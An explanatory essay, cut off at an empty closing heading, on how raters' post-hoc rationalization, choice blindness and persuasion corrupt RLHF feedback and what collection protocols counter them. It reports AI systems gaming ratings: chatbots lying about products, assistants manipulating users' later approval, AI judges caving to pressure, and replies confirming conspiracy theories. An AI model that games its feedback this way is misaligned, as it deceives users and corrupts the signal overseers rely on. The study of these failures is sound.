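# Designing Human Feedback for AI So That Raters Do Not Rationalize What Happened

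## What is post-hoc rationalization, and how does it corrupt feedback to AI?

Post-hoc rationalization means finding reasons, after the fact, to approve of a choice or outcome that one would not have approved of beforehand. It matters to AI developers because they train and test their systems on human approval, which people sometimes give after the system has already changed their situation.

Suppose a tenant asks an AI assistant to find a place to live, and it narrows the search to two flats at the same rent. Flat A is beside a railway station, and flat B is on a quiet street twenty minutes further out. The assistant picks flat A, and the tenant signs a twelve-month lease and moves in. Three months later, the tenant gets a message asking how the assistant did, and replies that it was a good choice because you get used to the trains and the longer commute would have been miserable. Flat A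 may really have been better, but the same tenant, living in flat B, might have praised the quiet and the evening walk home and called that a good choice too, so we can't tell from the reply alone whether flat A was the better choice.

### From a tenant's reply to a training signal

A rater is a person whose judgment developers use to evaluate or train an AI system. A language model that does the same job is an AI judge. Developers usually turn ratings into behaviour through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) divides into three stages. First, raters compare two responses or score a single one. Then a second model, the reward model, learns to predict those ratings. Finally, the developers fine-tune the language model to earn high scores from the reward model, which now stands in for the raters.

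As Ghafouri and colleagues explain, the procedure assumes that each person has a preference, that the rating task captures it, and that aggregation recovers the signal when people disagree. Rationalization undermines the second assumption. The tenant may well have had a firm view about railway noise before moving in, but a question asked three months later no longer captures it.

Collecting more replies does not fix this. Tenants' accidental wrong clicks tend to cancel out, but if nearly every tenant defends the flat they live in, a thousand replies give a very precise estimate that is still biased towards their own flats. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) likewise distinguishes random noise, which aggregation can deal with, from errors that the way a question is asked builds into the preference itself.

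### Failure as later disapproval

A developer needs a definition of failure to decide whether the assistant failed this tenant. One attractive definition is that an AI system fails when it brings about an outcome that people would later disapprove of. Under this definition, nobody has to list everything they want in advance, which is hard even for a flat. It also allows for people learning what matters to them by living with an outcome.

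*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) already uses a similar definition. It counts an AI system's behaviour as misaligned if it causes harm for "intrinsic reasons" that the designers would not endorse. Intrinsic reasons are factors that the system could in principle have predicted. If the assistant chose flat A and the boiler broke down without warning, the choice was a mistake, but it was misaligned if the assistant chose the flat because tenants near stations happen to fill in surveys more cheerfully, and the tenant suffered as a result. However, this definition depends on what the designers would endorse, and it concerns reasons more than results.

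Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, come closer to the tenant's case. They let a person's way of evaluating things, θ, change over time, and compare eight objectives that an AI system might pursue on that person's behalf. Their "final reward" objective is to maximize

Σₜ R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁; θ_H)

where sₜ is the state of the world at step t, aₜ is the AI's action, and θ_H is the person's way of evaluating at the last step, H. The person as they finally are scores every step, including the first. The intuition behind it is that people refine their judgments as they go. The trouble is that the AI can affect θ_H. In the paper's running example Alice asks for help with eating healthily, and an assistant trained to maximize her future satisfaction learns that soothing her worries works better than holding her to the plan. Alice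 ends up satisfied, and sincerely so, though at the outset she might have found the result horrifying. Carroll and colleagues call this objective "carte blanche for influence incentives", and they have a toy case in which manipulation is optimal even for a system that plans a single step ahead. They also suggest that one can view standard RLHF as similar to this objective, since raters judge the model's outputs retrospectively.

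Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, worries that people find too many failures in hindsight, whereas rationalization leads them to find too few. The paper argues that intentions are easy to reconstruct afterwards, so people can describe almost any harmful consequence as "unintended" once it has happened. It proposes fixing the target in advance, much as negligence law judges an act by what was knowable at the time. Both errors can affect feedback on the same assistant, as when one tenant blames it for a burst pipe nobody could have foreseen and another forgives it for a flat that was plainly wrong for them.

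The "would" in "would later disapprove" is hypothetical, so anyone who applies the definition has to replace it with something measurable. The obvious substitute is whether people do disapprove when asked. Later endorsement, meaning a person's approval of an outcome after living with it, then becomes the test of success. If a tenant would have hated the idea of flat A but has since invented reasons to like it, the case is not counted as a failure. If the tenant's approval is also used to train a reward model, training rewards the assistant for having caused the failure.

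### Telling the errors apart

Several different things can make the tenant's reply misleading, and they call for different remedies.

*Rationalization is rational* (Cushman, 2020) describes rationalization as the reverse of rational action, in which people use their beliefs and desires to decide what to do. People who rationalize have already acted. They work out which beliefs and desires would have made the action sensible, and then often adopt them. The standard explanation is cognitive dissonance. People find it unpleasant when their thoughts conflict with their actions, and since they can't change what they did, they change what they think. Cushman thinks this habit is useful on average, so a judgment that changed this way is not necessarily worse. But it harms feedback because raters who adopt these beliefs and desires report them sincerely, so promising anonymity or asking for honesty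 will not help much.

Choice-supportive bias is the narrower tendency to rate or remember an option as better because one chose it. A tenant who had picked flat A personally might now remember flat B as darker than it was. In the example, the assistant picked the flat, but the tenant may still be biased towards it. *Choice-Supportive Misremembering*, a review, reports that when experimenters simply assigned people an option, memory leaned slightly towards the option they had not received. When people believed that the assignment served their best interest, they misremembered in favour of the assigned option about as much as people who had chosen freely. The second condition seems closer to the case of an assistant that people engage to look after their interests. These findings are about memory, so applying them to ratings of an AI system is an extrapolation.

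People can also rationalize things they did not choose. *Inaugurating Rationalization*, which reports three field studies, finds that people rationalize new policies and a new president more in the days just after the policies take effect or the president takes office than in the days just before. The tenant could likewise start rationalizing the move on the morning it happens.

Outcome bias is judging a decision by how it turned out instead of by what was known when it was made. Suppose the railway cancels its night freight trains a week after the tenant moves in. The flat is now pleasant, and the tenant credits the assistant for what was luck. If a pipe bursts instead, the tenant blames the assistant for something that wasn't its fault. Unlike rationalization, then, outcome bias has no built-in tendency towards approval.

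Hindsight bias is the belief, after learning an outcome, that it was more predictable than it was. The tenant with the burst pipe now insists that the faint stain on the ceiling was a clear warning. Hindsight bias often makes outcome bias worse, because an assistant that missed an "obvious" warning looks careless as well as unlucky.

Choice blindness occurs when people don't notice that their choice has been swapped and give reasons for the option they did not pick. Suppose the tenant told the assistant to take flat B, but the assistant booked flat A and the confirmation read "your choice: flat A". A choice-blind tenant would move in and explain why they liked A. This also happens with AI feedback. In a small experiment by Wu, 50 raters chose between AI responses and failed to notice 91% of the swaps. When a rater misses a swap, the stored preference and the reason for it both support the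 option the rater did not choose.

Ordinary persuasion by the AI is different again. If the assistant writes before the tenant signs that the station is "barely audible", and the tenant believes it, the tenant has a false belief about the flat, but their tastes have not changed and they have no act to defend. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) study this error in *RLHS*. They argue that a rater who judges on the spot has to predict the results of the AI's advice, and that the advice can distort the prediction. They trained shopping chatbots on immediate ratings from a language model playing the customer. During training, satisfaction rose while true utility, which depended on the price and on whether the purchase met the customer's requirement, fell below zero. One chatbot told a customer who wanted an 8K screen that two of the products had one, when none did.

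People can discover this kind of persuasion by living with the outcome, since the trains run at five in the morning whatever the assistant wrote about them. But living with the outcome also triggers rationalization, so waiting until people know how things turned out reduces the first error and encourages the second. Most of the difficulty in designing this kind of feedback comes from that conflict. The two errors also overlap a little, because rationalization can change beliefs about facts as well as tastes. Cushman cites the finding that people think a horse is more likely to win once they have bet on it.

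### A simple model of the damage

A formula helps to show how much harm this could do. It is an illustration and does not come from data. Let v be the rating, from 0 to 10, that the tenant would report without rationalizing. Let c be a fixed level of approval towards which people drift when they defend what they have, and let λ, between 0 and 1, be the strength of the drift. The rating the developer sees is

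r = (1 − λ)v + λc

At λ = 0 the tenant reports v, and at λ = 1 the tenant rates every flat c. The formula is unrealistic in at least one way, because it lowers the rating of an excellent flat towards c, which isn't really what people do when they rationalize. The relevant case is when v is below c.

Suppose flat A is worth 3 to this tenant, flat B is worth 8, and c is also 8. The true gap is 5 points. With λ = 0.8, flat A gets 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 8 = 7 and flat B gets 8, so the visible gap is 1 point. The number of ratings needed to detect a gap is proportional to the inverse square of its size, so a gap one fifth as large takes about 25 times as many ratings at the same noise. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 3 points, then at the usual 5% significance and 80% power, detecting the 5-point gap takes roughly 6 tenants per flat, and detecting the 1-point gap takes roughly 141.

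The factor of 25 holds when rationalization shrinks the gap but not the scatter, because the scatter comes from other sources, such as raters' moods or different ways of using the scale. If rationalization shrank both by the same factor, a developer could multiply every rating by five and lose nothing.

If any rating below 5 counts as disapproval, and so as a failure, Flat A fails at the tenant's unrationalized rating of 3 but passes at the observed 7. A λ of 0.4 would be enough to raise its rating to 5, which passes. At λ = 0.8, even a flat worth 0 is rated 6.4, so no flat can register as a failure, and a developer would see a failure rate of zero even from a terrible assistant.

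So far λ has been the same for both flats, so B still beats A, though by a smaller margin. The problem is worse when the AI can change λ. The rating changes with λ at a rate of c − v, which is positive whenever v is below c and is largest for the worst outcomes. It changes with v at a rate of only 1 − λ. For the tenant in flat A at λ = 0.8, the assistant could gain half a point by finding a flat 2.5 points better or by raising λ to 0.9. Raising λ might take only a few lines in the follow-up message, reminding the tenant that the station saves forty minutes a day and that quiet streets feel isolated in winter. Flat A then scores 7.5, while a flat truly worth 7, whose tenant received no such message and did no rationalizing, scores 7. The ratings now rank the worse flat first, and more data would only make that ranking look more certain.

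Training strengthens whatever scores well, and messages full of justifications would score well even if the assistant didn't understand the tenant's psychology or intend anything. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) reports a related result. When raters see only part of what happened, standard RLHF gives the model an incentive to inflate its performance and justify its behavior in undesirable ways.

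Justifications may not be the only way an assistant can influence λ. *Reactance Versus Rationalization* found that people who faced a restriction that was certain to take effect came to view it more favourably, while people who were told the same restriction was less than certain came to view it less favourably. If λ depends in this way on how stuck a person feels, an assistant that steers tenants into leases without a break clause would get better ratings than one that keeps their options open. The findings on assigned options suggest that reassuring tenants that the assistant chose with their interests at heart could have a similar effect. Both are extrapolations, but they suggest that the system being rated partly controls λ.

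### What endorsement reveals about the other flat

The same point has a second form that needs no scale and no λ. A developer wants to know whether flat A or flat B was better for the tenant, and learns that the tenant endorses flat A. Bayes' rule gives the effect of that news:

new odds that A was better = old odds × P(endorses A, if A was better) / P(endorses A, if B was better)

The fraction is the likelihood ratio. Suppose this tenant has a 90% chance of endorsing whichever flat they end up in, whether it is the better one or the worse one. The ratio is then 0.9 / 0.9 = 1, so their endorsement doesn't change the odds. Feedback from a thousand such tenants wouldn't change the odds either. The developer would have a 90% approval rate but no evidence about whether the assistant chooses well.

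If tenants endorse the better flat 95% of the time and the worse one 90% of the time, an endorsement raises the odds that the tenant has the better flat by a factor of only about 1.06, while a complaint halves them (0.05 / 0.10). Where approval is the default, the rare complaints therefore carry most of the information, and an assistant that learns to talk people out of complaining removes the developer's best evidence.

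The argument does not show that the tenant is rationalizing, because both flats might be lovely. The tenant would then honestly endorse either one, and the ratio would again be 1. We cannot tell from the tenant's endorsement of the flat they took whether they would be happy anywhere or would talk themselves into being happy anywhere. To tell the difference, we need a counterfactual alternative, which is an option that was available but not taken, with an account of what would have followed from it. Here that is flat B, with some idea of what three months there would have been like.

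In the formula, the ratings still carry some information about the truth as long as λ is below 1, since 7 is still less than 8. If the developer converts those ratings to a yes or a no with the cutoff at 5, both flats count as endorsed every time and that information is lost. Graded ratings are therefore worth keeping even when rationalization is strong, though they will probably take effort to interpret.

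### Which error each protocol targets

Four ways of collecting feedback try to get round these problems, and each goes after a different source of error.

A pre-outcome judgment is a rating, forecast or list of criteria that the rater records before they can know the result. For example, a tenant writes down "quiet matters more to me than the commute" before being offered any flats. This is meant to prevent outcome bias, hindsight bias and the rationalizing that begins once a result is real. It does not prevent persuasion, because the tenant is still making a prediction, which others can influence. Rationalizing can also start before the outcome. *Sour grapes, sweet lemons, and the anticipatory rationalization of the status quo* reports that people find an event more desirable the more likely it seems, if the event matters to them. A tenant who already knows they will get flat A may therefore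 have started defending it.

That last condition is the reason to use an uncommitted rater, who neither made the choice being judged nor has to live with or answer for it. For example, a stranger who reads the tenant's criteria and inspects both flats has not signed a lease and so has no choice of their own to justify. This protocol is meant to remove choice-supportive bias and the wish to feel content with one's own circumstances.

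In a blinded comparison, the rater sees flat A and flat B side by side without knowing which one the tenant took. This is meant to reduce the rater's bias towards whatever actually happened. Showing the rater the rejected alternative also allows the likelihood ratio to differ from 1, because the rater can now prefer it to the flat the assistant chose.

Simulated hindsight means showing a rater the consequences a model predicts for an action before asking for the rating. This model is called the world model. In the tenant's case, it might describe a typical week in flat A, including the five o'clock trains. Liang and colleagues designed the method to counter persuasion, so that the rater no longer has to rely on a forecast influenced by the assistant's own sales talk. The rater should also have less to rationalize, because they have not signed anything or moved anywhere.

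## How often do raters defend whatever was chosen?

The four protocols add cost and delay, so a developer needs to know how strongly raters favour a choice once somebody has made it. Psychology experiments since the 1950s show a real but moderate effect, which the best-known experimental design exaggerates. There is less evidence about raters of AI systems, and it is newer. Some of it comes from people who had little preference to defend.

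### The free-choice experiment

In *Postdecision Changes in Desirability of Alternatives* (1956), Brehm showed each participant eight manufactured articles worth about $15 to $30, including a toaster, a desk lamp, a stop watch and a portable radio. Participants rated how desirable each one was, chose between two of them, and then rated them again. On average, the rating of the chosen article rose and that of the rejected one fell. Psychologists call the sum of the rise and the fall the spread, and they usually explained it by cognitive dissonance.

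Later experiments repeatedly found the same spread. But in 2010 Chen and Risen argued in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* that the spread would appear even if choosing changed nobody's preferences. A rating is an imperfect measure of how much someone likes a thing, and a choice is a second measure of it. Suppose Jane and John both rank one print slightly above another, and then Jane picks the higher-ranked print and John picks the lower. John probably never preferred the first print by as much as his ranking suggested, so his next ranking is likely to reflect that, whether or not choosing changed his preferences.

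Suppose 100 people rate flat A and flat B, and all of them give both flats 6 out of 10. Fifty of them actually like A better, with true ratings of 7 for A and 5 for B, and the other fifty feel the reverse, but random errors of about a point happened to produce ties. Each person then chooses the flat they like better. When they rate the flats again, the errors average out, so the chosen flat gets 7 on average and the rejected flat gets 5. The experimenter records a spread of 2 points, although nobody's taste has changed.

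Chen and Risen found the same mistake in a 2007 study of four-year-olds and capuchin monkeys by Egan, Santos and Bloom. The researchers took three items that a child liked equally, A, B and C. After choosing A over B, the child chose between B and C. The researchers expected B to win half the time if the first choice had no effect. It won only 37% of the time, which they took as a sign that rejecting B had made the children like it less. However, a child who prefers A to B must rank the items in one of three orders: A-B-C, A-C-B or C-A-B. C beats B in two of those three. If all three orders were equally common, B should win about 33% of the time without any change of taste, which is close to the 37% observed.

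Adding a control group of people who never chose did not solve the problem. About a quarter of choosers typically pick the item they had ranked lower. Experimenters often excluded these people, then compared the remaining choosers with everyone in the control group. This removed choosers whose rankings were likely to move the "wrong" way, but left similar people in the control group.

Chen and Risen also offered a proof, which assumes that ratings and choices both partly reflect stable preferences and that ratings do so imperfectly. Alós-Ferrer and Shi, in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, showed that the theorem is incorrect as stated, though they could partly recover it. One step looks doubtful even without their analysis. The proof assumes that a gap between two first ratings will on average persist in the second ratings, but noisy measurements that start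 far apart tend to be closer when repeated. The tied flats in the example avoid this problem because they have no gap to shrink. Alós-Ferrer and Shi also point out that spread appears when people choose blind, where a choice can't reveal what they already liked, so the flaw in the free-choice method, though real, does not account for all of the spread.

### What remains after the correction

To separate the two explanations, Chen and Risen asked 80 students to rank fifteen postcard-sized art prints twice. Every student also chose between the prints they had first ranked 7th and 9th. Half of them chose before the second ranking. The other half chose after it and did not know beforehand that they would be asked to, so the choice could not have caused any change between their two rankings.

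The spread was 2.20 places for students who chose in between and 1.75 for students who had not chosen yet, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The students who had not yet chosen therefore showed about four fifths of the apparent effect of choosing. When Chen and Risen analysed the same data in the traditional way, they got a statistically significant "effect" of choice.

One objection is that these students had little to rationalize, since they made twelve choices and expected to receive only one of the posters. In a second experiment, 100 students knew they would get the print they picked. The spread was 1.94 places for those who had chosen and 0.94 for those who had not. The difference of one place just missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.06).

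Other researchers later ran experiments that control for the flaw. Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021) combined 43 of them, with 2,191 participants in all, in *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*. They found an average effect of 0.40 standard deviations (d = 0.40, 95% confidence interval 0.32 to 0.49) and no evidence that publication bias explained it. If we treat this as a difference between two groups with bell-shaped scores, a randomly picked chooser would show more spread than a randomly picked non-chooser about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect. Chen and Risen's second experiment, which made people doubt the effect, works out at about d = 0.38, quite close to the later estimate.

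The effect may not extend to every kind of choice. *Does Choice Change Preferences?* (2021), a large preregistered online experiment with incentives, found no support for the effect in decisions under risk. One guess is that people's liking for a picture shifts more easily than their liking for a gamble.

In the second art-print experiment, choosing widened the gap by about one place in a list of fifteen. That is enough to reverse the order of two neighbouring prints, but far too small to turn someone's least favourite print into their favourite. The drift of λ = 0.8 in the earlier formula, which shrank a 5-point gap to 1 point, is extreme by comparison. In feedback about the tenant's flats, a moderate bias would often hide the difference between a flat worth 6 and a flat worth 7, but would less often hide the difference between 3 and 8.

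However, these students ranked pictures a few minutes after choosing one, whereas a tenant has signed a lease and lived in the flat for a year. That year gives the tenant more to justify and more time to do it, but it also exposes them to the flat's faults, such as the noise of a train at five every morning. The art-print experiments don't show which of these effects matters more.

### Memory, and defending the wrong choice

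A rater who has to judge from memory can also misremember the options. In *LLM Agents Can Be Choice-Supportive Biased Evaluators*, Zhuang, Cao and colleagues cite Mather and Johnson's 2000 study among those showing that choice-supportive bias can take the form of false memory. People falsely remember good features in the option they chose and bad features in the one they rejected. In a later version of the task, by Henkel and Mather, participants choose between pairs of options, each with ten features such as "very comfortable seats" or an "unidentified rattling sound". They then assign each feature on a list to an option. Some of the listed features are new and belong to neither option.

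People may misremember in favor of their choice because they are guessing sensibly, as well as because they want to feel good about it. If I have forgotten which car rattled, I might reasonably guess that it was the one I turned down, because I probably had a reason for turning it down. Either cause leaves a developer with much the same problem. A tenant who compares flat A with flat B after three months is comparing it with a flat B that is partly made up, and asking them to think harder will not recover the details they have forgotten.

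*Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005), the original choice-blindness study, tested what happens when people are wrong about which option they chose. The researchers showed participants pairs of women's faces, asked which was more attractive, then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for reasons. On 3 of the 15 pairs, they used a card trick to hand over the other photograph. *This is the person you selected* (2014) reports that participants missed 308 of the 354 swaps, or 87%. *Thinking and Intelligence* adds that there were 120 students, and that they later voiced suspicion about roughly another 10% of the swaps. Even if those count as detected, more than three quarters of the swaps went undetected.

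Chen and Risen's objection has less force here because participants had just rejected the face they were now praising, so they probably had not liked it better all along. Wu also cites follow-up studies in which swapping faces influenced people's later choices between faces, and swapping their answers to political questions shifted how they intended to vote. So people can come to like something more merely because they believe they chose it. However, a person who explains a swapped photograph may only be answering the question politely, so the explanation alone does not show whether, or how much, their liking has changed.

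### Swapped preferences in AI feedback

In a March 2026 preprint, Wu applied the same trick to the comparisons developers use for RLHF. Wu recruited 50 people through Prolific, a site for paid research participants, and gave each person 20 pairs of AI responses. They picked the better response in each pair, and on about half the pairs they also had to justify their pick on the next page. On four pairs, that page showed the response they had rejected, under the heading "You selected this response as the better one." It did not show the other response or any label they could check against.

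Participants objected to 18 of the 200 swaps, which gives the 91% miss rate mentioned earlier (95% confidence interval 86.2% to 94.2%). Thirty-nine of the 50 participants missed all four of their swaps. One of them had picked an answer that traced Lucifer's title "morning star" to the planet Venus. After the swap, this person praised the other answer, which claims that Lucifer is itself a planet, for "specific and accurate information".

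What raters wrote suggests that they defend the swapped response less often than the 91% implies. Only 42 of the 200 justifications (21%) clearly defended it by drawing on its content, as in the Lucifer case. Another 69 (34.5%) fitted the response the person had originally chosen, so these raters still seemed to be defending their own pick even though the other response was on the screen. Another 71 (35.5%) were too vague to fit either, such as "Good response. I like it".

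Some participants may have noticed a swap without mentioning it. Nine objected to none of their swaps but described the manipulation in a questionnaire afterwards. Wu argues that this makes no difference to a developer, because an unvoiced doubt never reaches the training data. That is a fair point about training data, but whether participants noticed still matters if we want to know whether they are rationalizing or just getting through a paid task.

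Many of these preferences also seem to have been weak from the start. Participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time, where chance would give 50%. It is not very surprising that someone who barely prefers one answer to the other can give a reason for either.

The study has other limits. It has one author and 50 participants, and it used language models to decide who had noticed a swap and which response each justification matched, though Wu checked the matching by hand. Ordinary annotation platforms do not swap people's answers, and they often keep both responses on the screen. Wu also did not ask the participants to rate the responses again, so the experiment shows that people are not firmly committed to these judgments and often accept a wrong record of them, but not that they think better of a response because they chose it.

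### Do AI judges do the same?

AI judges can also accept a false account of what they chose, even though they can check what they wrote a moment ago. Wu tested fifteen models from eight providers on 200 pairs of responses. Each model picked a response and gave its reasons, then received a calm message that said it had picked the other response and asked it to elaborate. Nine models accepted the false attribution at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six accepted it between 4.1% and 33.0% of the time.

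The models' own reasoning was still in the conversation during this test, so they may have spotted the error by comparing the message with it. Wu therefore repeated the test with only the models' picks in the conversation. In the most striking case, DeepSeek-R1 went from accepting 1.5% of the false attributions to accepting 51.7%. Acceptance rose significantly in four of the fifteen models and fell in one. Six models caught nearly every false attribution with or without their reasoning. Wu suggests that they do this by going back to the original responses and working out which one they would have preferred.

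Wu also reports that models gave way more easily when their preference was weak, meaning that they had sided with the response human annotators rejected. This is only an indirect measure of how sure the models were.

Open pressure had a much larger effect. In another condition, Wu correctly told the model which response it had chosen, but said that the other was much better and that it should reconsider. Thirteen models gave in at a median rate of 91.4%, and a coding error spoiled this condition for the other two. Giving in is almost the opposite of rationalization, because the model abandons its own choice, but the feedback can end up just as biased. If the conversation reveals that the tenant is happy with flat A, an AI judge that defers to the tenant will favour flat A, even though it has nothing of its own to justify. The fifteen models include fairly old ones, such as GPT-4o-mini and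 Llama 3.3 70B, so the exact rates may not carry over to newer judges.

Zhuang and colleagues tested 17 language models for choice-supportive bias, starting with the memory task that has ten features per option. Most models tended to assign good features to the option they had chosen. GPT models also assigned it more of the bad features, which suggests a general tendency to assign features to the chosen option rather than a bias toward good ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed no significant bias, and larger models generally showed less than smaller ones from the same family.

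Because a model can look up the features earlier in the conversation, the researchers designed a second task that did not depend on memory and ran it on 19 models. One agent chose between two candidates, each with three good, three bad and three neutral traits. A second agent, which knew the decision, then interpreted the neutral traits. GPT-4o scored each interpretation from −5 (unfavourable) to 5 (favourable). All 19 models interpreted the rejected candidate's neutral traits unfavourably, and most were favourable or roughly neutral about the chosen candidate's. The researchers gave the same kind of task to 284 university-educated people, who averaged 2.11 for the chosen option and −2.17 for the rejected one, a gap of 4.28 points. Many of the models had a smaller gap.

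Chen and Risen's objection applies to this task too. The researchers assigned the traits at random, so neither candidate was better on average. But in any single run, the model presumably picks the candidate it rates as stronger, and it might interpret that candidate's neutral traits favorably even if nobody had made a choice.

A further test avoids most of this problem because it adds only two words to the prompt, changing "was chosen" to "was chosen by you". The average score for the chosen option rose from 2.30 to 3.50, and the score for the rejected option fell from −1.6 to −2.3, so the gap grew from 3.9 to 5.8 points. Telling the model that the choice was its own added 1.9 points, about a third of the final gap. The rest could come from the choice or from an existing preference. The human participants had made their own choices, so "by you" seems the fairer wording for comparing the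 model with people, and under that wording the model's gap is larger than theirs.

Based on these results, Zhuang and colleagues recommend using a larger model from the same family and keeping wording like "by you" out of the prompt. They also suggest more balanced training data and having agents reflect on their own bias, but they did not test either.

### What bad labels do to a reward model

In a third experiment, Wu tested how much damage wrong preference labels do, whatever the cause of the errors, and whether a developer would notice. Wu trained reward models on a public Anthropic dataset of about 160,000 human comparisons, after randomly swapping the preferred and rejected responses in 0% to 50% of them. The models were DeBERTa, with 86 million parameters, and Gemma-2-2B, with 2 billion.

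Wu measured the reward margin, the difference between the model's scores for the preferred and rejected responses. DeBERTa's margin halved when 16.3% of the labels were wrong, and Gemma's halved at 32.6%. Pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs in which the model scores the preferred response higher, fell only slightly. DeBERTa lost 0.9 percentage points with 10% of the labels wrong, 2.5 points with 20% and 4.5 points with 30%.

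A short calculation shows why the two measures come apart. These reward models learn margins that match the log odds of a preference:

margin = ln(p / (1 − p))

where p is the share of raters who prefer the first response. If 90% prefer it, the margin is ln 9, or about 2.20. Now swap 18.75% of the labels at random. The share that appears to prefer the first response becomes 0.9 × 0.8125 + 0.1 × 0.1875 = 0.75, and the margin becomes ln 3, or about 1.10. That is exactly half, but the first response still wins. Random swaps weaken the model's preferences long before they reverse them, and accuracy only registers reversals.

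This is a problem for developers who rely on accuracy to check their data. Wu found that statistical tests could detect even 10% corruption, but the tests require several trained models or a reference that the developer knows is clean.

Which labels are wrong also matters. Wu swapped 30% of the labels, once on the pairs with the largest margins and once on the pairs with the smallest. Swapping the clear cases changed 23% of DeBERTa's preferences on the test pairs. Swapping the close calls changed 40%, nearly as many as the 44% that changed when half of all the labels were swapped at random. This matters for rationalization because a moderate bias towards the chosen option would mostly reverse close calls. But rationalized labels would also lean consistently towards whatever the rater chose or received, which Wu's experiment did not test.

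To measure the effect on an AI system's output, Wu generated 64 responses to each of 200 prompts and selected the one each reward model scored highest. A reward model trained on the uncorrupted labels then scored the selected responses. When half the labels had been swapped, the selected responses were no better than random ones, as expected, since labels that are wrong half the time carry no information. The corrupted model's own scores for its selections still rose as the number of responses grew. The highest of 64 scores will usually exceed the highest of 8 even if the scores are meaningless, so such a rise is not evidence of improvement.

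The 91% from the human study is the share of swaps that people missed. Ordinary annotation involves no swaps, so the 91% and the 16.3% together don't show that real preference data is ruined. Wu's experiments didn't measure what share of real labels is wrong because raters rationalized.

### People who regret what they did

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, provide evidence that some people complain about an AI system's advice after acting on it, which would not happen if rationalization were total. They used language models to classify conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, by what they call disempowerment potential. A conversation has this potential if it could lead the user to believe something false, or to hand over to the AI a moral judgment or a decision or action that depends on the user's values. For example, a user might ask for the exact text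 of a breakup message and seem ready to send it unchanged. Two of the four authors, Sharma and McCain, list Anthropic as their affiliation.

In a sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down, those with moderate or severe potential got a higher share of thumbs up than average. This held for all three types. It is worrying for anyone who trains on such ratings, but it isn't clear evidence of rationalization. Many of these users may not have acted on anything yet, and people may simply enjoy hearing that they are right. The ratings also come only from users who chose to give one, and nobody knows how they would have rated a less agreeable reply.

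The researchers also tested whether one of Anthropic's reward models favoured disempowering replies. They wrote 360 artificial prompts that invited such replies and used the model's scores to choose among up to 32 responses to each. This did little to change the rate of disempowering replies. The scores therefore did not favour them in the way raw user ratings would suggest, but did not reliably discourage them either.

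Ratings were lower where the conversation contained signs that the harm had actually happened. When users had handed over an action or a value judgment and showed signs of having gone against their own values, the share of thumbs up was well below average. Some had sent partners or relatives messages that the AI had drafted, then came back to write "it wasn't me" or "I should have listened to my own intuition". They could not take the messages back and had good reason to justify sending them, but they didn't. Buyers in Liang and colleagues' shopping study also gave lower ratings once they learned what they had bought.

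Users who had adopted a distorted view of reality were the exception, giving a higher share of thumbs up than average. Some had ended relationships or lost money over conspiracy theories that the AI had confirmed, and most of them still believed the theories. This fits rationalization, but also ordinary persuasion, since someone who still believes a false claim has no reason to regret acting on it.

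These cases are rare. In a separate sample of 1.5 million conversations from December 2025, the researchers found signs of harmful action in 0.018% (about 270) and signs of adopted false beliefs in 0.048% (about 720). They found no harmful value judgments in that sample, so the low ratings for that group may come from only a few conversations.

The way the researchers identified cases is also a problem. They often recognized a harmful action by the user's expression of regret, and users who express regret can be expected to give fewer thumbs up. The researchers would probably have missed a user who sent the message, damaged a friendship and then decided it was for the best, as well as one who regretted it but never came back to the chat. The study therefore shows that regret can persist after a choice and show up in the ratings, but not how often this happens. To measure that, researchers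 would have to follow up with everyone who acted on the advice, including the people who never returned.

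## What is gained by collecting judgments before the outcome is known?

Some Claude users who regretted sending a message said they'd had doubts beforehand. Nobody recorded those doubts at the time, so we know of them only from complaints made after things went wrong. Asking for a judgment before the outcome would have captured the doubts. Experiments give good reason to think that knowing the result distorts ratings, so early judgments are worth collecting. But a rater who judges early has only the plan to go on, and an AI system can make a bad plan sound sensible.

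### Three ways to ask early

The simplest way is to hide the result. The developer ends the record of what the assistant did for the tenant at the moment of booking. The rater sees the tenant's instructions, the two listings, whatever the assistant looked up and the reasons it gave, but not the burst pipe or the tenant's review. The developer must also remove anything that hints at the outcome, even a file name like "complaints". The rater scores the decision, and the developer locks the score before revealing the rest. This prevents outcome bias and hindsight bias, but the assistant can still persuade the rater, because its claim that the station is "barely audible" is in the record. If the rater is the tenant, who has already signed the lease, choice-supportive bias also remains.

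A developer can also ask for criteria before the search begins. The tenant writes that the bedroom must be quiet, that the commute must take less than fifty minutes, and that quiet counts twice as much as the commute. The developer saves the list with a date before the tenant sees any flats, and later scores refer to it. If the tenant changes the list, the developer records the change as a dated addition and keeps the original. This makes it hard for the tenant to decide after the move that the commute was what mattered all along. The tenant could still decide that a flat with a train passing at five every morning counts as quiet, so a measurable criterion, such as the noise level in the bedroom at 5 a.m., works better.

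The developer can also ask the tenant to predict, before moving in, how they will rate flat A after three months, and ideally how they would rate flat B. Three months later, the developer asks for the actual rating without showing the tenant the forecast, then compares the two. Suppose the tenant predicted 4 for flat A and now gives it a 7. The forecast doesn't remove any bias from the 7, but it shows that the rating is three points higher than the tenant expected. The trains may be quieter than the tenant feared, or the tenant may have talked themselves into liking the flat. If the tenant also predicted 8 for flat B, the developer has an estimate of the gap between the flats from before living in flat A could shrink it.

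The forecast has to be in writing because people misremember what they expected. In *Older and younger adults' hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes*, participants' memories of their expectations shifted by about 7 points towards the outcome they had since learned. The same participants rated the outcome as less foreseeable afterwards than before, the reverse of the usual hindsight bias. So a tenant can honestly say that they never saw an outcome coming and still misreport what they had predicted.

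### What a known result does to a rating

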